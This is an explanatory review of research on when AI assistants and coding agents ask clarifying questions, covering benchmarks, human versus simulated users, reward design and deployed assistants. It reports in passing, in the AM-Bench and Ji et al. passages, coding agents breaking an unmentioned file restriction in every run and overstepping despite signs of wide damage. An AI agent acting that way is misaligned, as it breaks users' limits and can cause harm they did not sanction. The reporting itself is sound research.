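When models had all the facts, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the failures came from missing information. A task has about three relevant facts on average. If a model has an independent 52% chance of obtaining each one, it obtains all three 14% of the time.

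The three models that asked regularly learned the relevant facts only slightly more often than they learned the twins. This difference is uncertain, because each model did each task once and the uncertainty ranges for the two shares overlap. It disappeared on the 17 tasks in the main group of large problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

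The models also stopped asking too early. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked roughly four questions per task, even though there was no penalty for asking and the operator could send up to 15 messages.

The benchmark is harder than a normal conversation because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. Asking "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, but a real dispatcher might respond by mentioning vehicle 1 straight away. The failure rates may therefore be higher than in an office where the assistant can ask open questions.

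After up to two revisions, the average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62 while asking almost no questions, because a rejection signaled that something was wrong. A study that scores only the final result can therefore credit a model with asking good questions when it mostly learned from its mistakes.

### People leave out the correction

To find out how people answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. They compared these sessions with two simulated operators. The default was a language model given the facts and a prompt. They calibrated the other on the human sessions to accept, reject, hint and correct about as often as people do.

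| | People | Default simulator | Calibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that leave out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that were optimal | 82% | 83% | 77% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

The 43% is striking because the participants had the facts in front of them and could see a check of each plan. Still, they often wrote only that the plan was wrong, or gave a hint. Users without this help will sometimes not know which fact the assistant needs.

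The draft example shows how this can affect an assistant that acts first. The assistant had a 30% chance of summarising the wrong budget, a wrong draft subtracted 1 and a question subtracted 0.5. Suppose the user now has many budget files, and the assistant keeps guessing wrongly until the user names the right one. If users leave out the name in 7% of rejections, acting first loses 0.32 on average, which is less than the 0.5 lost by asking. If they leave it out in 43%, acting first loses 0.53, so the assistant should ask first. But if the assistant responds to a bare "that's wrong" by asking which file the user meant, acting first loses only 0.36 and is better again.

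Many of the experiments on clarifying questions, including the tests of SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench and of REVOIR, used a language model to play the user. Tang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which these simulated users were wordier and more polite than people and revealed information earlier and more completely. Experiments with simulated users can make corrections look easier than they are.

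The errors don't all favour the assistant, though. The planner's first plan was impossible to carry out in 49% of sessions with the default simulator and 33% with people, perhaps partly because people revealed slightly more facts per reply. The final plans were about equally good, and the small differences could be due to chance. A simulator can therefore give a roughly correct final score but an inaccurate picture of how the assistant got there, which is a serious problem for a study of when to ask.

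Calibration helps, but the calibrated simulator's 48% partly results from its design, because it samples its behaviour from rates measured in some of the same participants. A test with new participants and other planners would be stronger evidence that the simulator can replace people.

### Stopping before there is enough information

Models also stop asking too early in simpler problems. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of them, the researchers know exactly how many missing facts the model needs in the worst case.

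For example, suppose the model knows only that an animal can swim, and the options are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Asking about gills is enough to identify the shark, but identifying the turtle also takes questions about eggs and feathers. Huang and colleagues test every animal that fits the clue, so a model can't do well just by guessing the most likely one. Other tests are easier to pass by guessing. In MediQ, a medical benchmark, one model answered 60% to 70% of cases correctly without asking anything.

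The models tested included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and several open-weight models. In the logic problems, they almost always recognised that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. When they had to name the missing facts, no model picked exactly the right two more than 40% of the time, or the right three more than 20% of the time. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. They could solve the problems once they had the facts, so their main difficulty was identifying which facts they needed.

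For 12 of the 14 models compared, a poor first question did little harm if the next one was better. Those conversations ended with enough information almost as often as conversations that began with a useful question, with a gap of at most five percentage points. When more facts were missing, models that kept asking questions for longer tended to do better. This is a correlation between models, so it doesn't prove that making a given model ask more would help.

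Models also generally gathered more of what they needed when they asked questions one at a time than when they sent the same number together. An assistant that judges the value of several questions together should therefore still ask them one at a time. In problems based on medical guidelines, models that asked about the right findings in the wrong order made more mistakes, even when they eventually had them all.

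### Coding agents and their set-up

An agent that writes software can look for missing details in the code as well as ask for them. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, after removing important details from the descriptions. It compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a pair of them, in which one wrote the code while the other watched for missing information. The single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks and the pair solved 69.4%.

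Daniel Vaughan's *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives more results from the June revision of the paper. The model solved 54.8% of the tasks without asking and 70.4% with complete descriptions. The pair of agents asked on 68.8% of tasks, about three questions each time. It solved 76.9% of the other tasks, compared with 77.6% for the version that couldn't ask, so it lost almost nothing by not asking.

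These figures imply that on the tasks where the pair asked, the success rate rose from about 44% to 66%. That is a gain of seven percentage points per question, so asking was worthwhile if the burden of a question was less than 7% of the value of a solved task. The same set-up with Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4%, so the two look equal on success rate alone, but it asked about 7.6 questions per task over the whole set, compared with 2.1 for Claude.

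In Matsnev's tests, it also helped to separate the search for missing information from the work itself, using a prompt instead of a second agent. In simulated household tasks, this approach scored 73% higher than a method with a single uncertainty rating on a combined measure of asking when needed and not asking otherwise, averaged over five models.

How often an assistant asks questions can depend more on its set-up than on its model. Daniel Vaughan's *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 rounds of clarification per task on another coding benchmark, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5 and 2.22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about seven times as many questions in the two-agent system.

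A larger test, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context. When the instructions were vague or incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three, which included OpenAI's Codex. Asking rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models.

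Agents were least likely to ask about restrictions they didn't know existed. When the instructions left out the goal, agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs. Nobody answered their questions, but Huang, Li and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have raised this to 36.6%. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs and broke the restriction every time. Complete answers would have raised their success rate from zero to only 3.2%, which implies that they asked in about one run in 20. Scoring these runs as failures is harsh because agents could have learned of the restriction only by asking, but a user who forgot to mention a rule would suffer the same harm.

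High stakes don't reliably make agents more careful. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode vague instructions for managing computer systems. They varied how clear the instructions were and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Signs that a mistake could do wide damage only weakly affected whether the agents overstepped, although an answer from the user is worth more when more is at stake.

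Newer methods ask better questions than the two-agent system. *CONTRA* (2026) collects many possible questions, then drops those whose answers would not change the program's behaviour. With a limit of five questions, it was better than Edwards and Schuster's method at asking the necessary questions and avoiding the rest with all four models tested (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

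Asking well may not be enough when a user reveals what they want gradually. Scale Labs tested coding agents with a simulated user who begins with vague instructions and adds requirements and feedback as the work goes on. The best models solved about half the tasks when they got everything in one message, and a quarter when they worked with this user.

### How training can discourage questions

Edwards and Schuster write that current agents are largely optimised to work autonomously. Developers can cause this unintentionally through the way they reward a model. Suppose they train the flight assistant by scoring either its next reply or the whole conversation, using the values from the original example.

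| What the developers measure | Book flight A at once | Ask "price or time?" first |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the next reply alone | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Value of the finished conversation | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Users who would prefer this finished conversation | 68% | 32% |

When an assistant asks a question before booking a flight, the user benefits only after answering it. Someone who rates only the assistant's next reply therefore sees extra work for the user and no booking. Rating the finished conversation corrects this, because the rating then includes the better flight the assistant chose with the user's answer.

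The last row shows a less obvious problem, which arises because many developers train models on choices between two responses instead of scores. The 60% of users who care about price would have got the right flight anyway, so they prefer the assistant that didn't ask. So do another 8%, who care about time but answer the question wrongly. The remaining 32% gain much more from the question than the others lose, but a count of preferences doesn't measure the size of the gain. Developers can avoid this by averaging each response's value over the users who might have sent the request before choosing the better one. Zhang and Choi, with Bradley Knox, have also proposed teaching models to ask by modelling later turns of the conversation.

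Real raters may favor questions more than this example assumes. But the questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues made people less careful as well as more satisfied, so satisfaction alone would be a poor reward.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes another option, which is to reward questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal and making later tool use more reliable. The paper reports that agents completed more tasks successfully, with very few extra exchanges.

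The link to later actions matters because a reward based only on bits would teach the flight assistant to repeat its question after the answer "price", and would also reward questions about twins.

Developers could have another language model judge which questions are worthwhile, but the judgments would depend heavily on which model they chose. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, had 11 open-weight models rate whether pieces of information were worth pursuing for a given purpose. For most pairs of models, the ratings correlated at only 0.2 to 0.6. These models were fairly small or old, and the ratings were not tied to a particular decision, so newer judges with a clear task might agree more. For planning problems, a solver could calculate the reward instead, giving the assistant credit for learning about vehicle 1 but not vehicle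 2.

Even with a good reward, a model can learn the wrong habits if the simulated users in training are unrealistic. If those users nearly always explain what is wrong with a plan, the model will learn to rely on corrections. It may then ask too few questions of people who just write "no".

### Deployed assistants

Developers also give their models general rules about asking. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the real-world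 effects of their actions.

This is close to the rule for acting first, in which an assistant asks when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the burden of a question. But OpenAI's rules don't quantify the loss or the burden. The rule would also not have been enough in Ask2Decide, because a model without information about vehicle 1's deadline may not detect that its plan depends on an assumption.

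Anthropic trains Claude to notice when it is unsure and ask for help, according to *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*, Darwin AI's summary of Anthropic's research on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Cosmic's summary of the research reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on simple ones.

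This pattern is encouraging, since hard tasks usually involve more choices that the user hasn't specified. But the figures don't show how many of the answers changed what Claude did. Darwin AI reports that 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. If the same shares apply to the most complex tasks, Claude asked the user to clarify a vague request in only about 2% of turns on those tasks.

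The interruptions give some idea of what Claude failed to ask. In 32% of them, people provided missing technical context. On the most complex tasks, that would also be about 2% of turns. People may therefore have volunteered missing information about as often as Claude asked them to explain an unclear request, although some of that information may have become relevant only after work began.

Users' habits also affect how much an agent needs to ask. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code tend to approve each step, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users therefore rely more on noticing mistakes, so an early question about a step that is hard to undo probably helps them more than it helps someone who checks every step.
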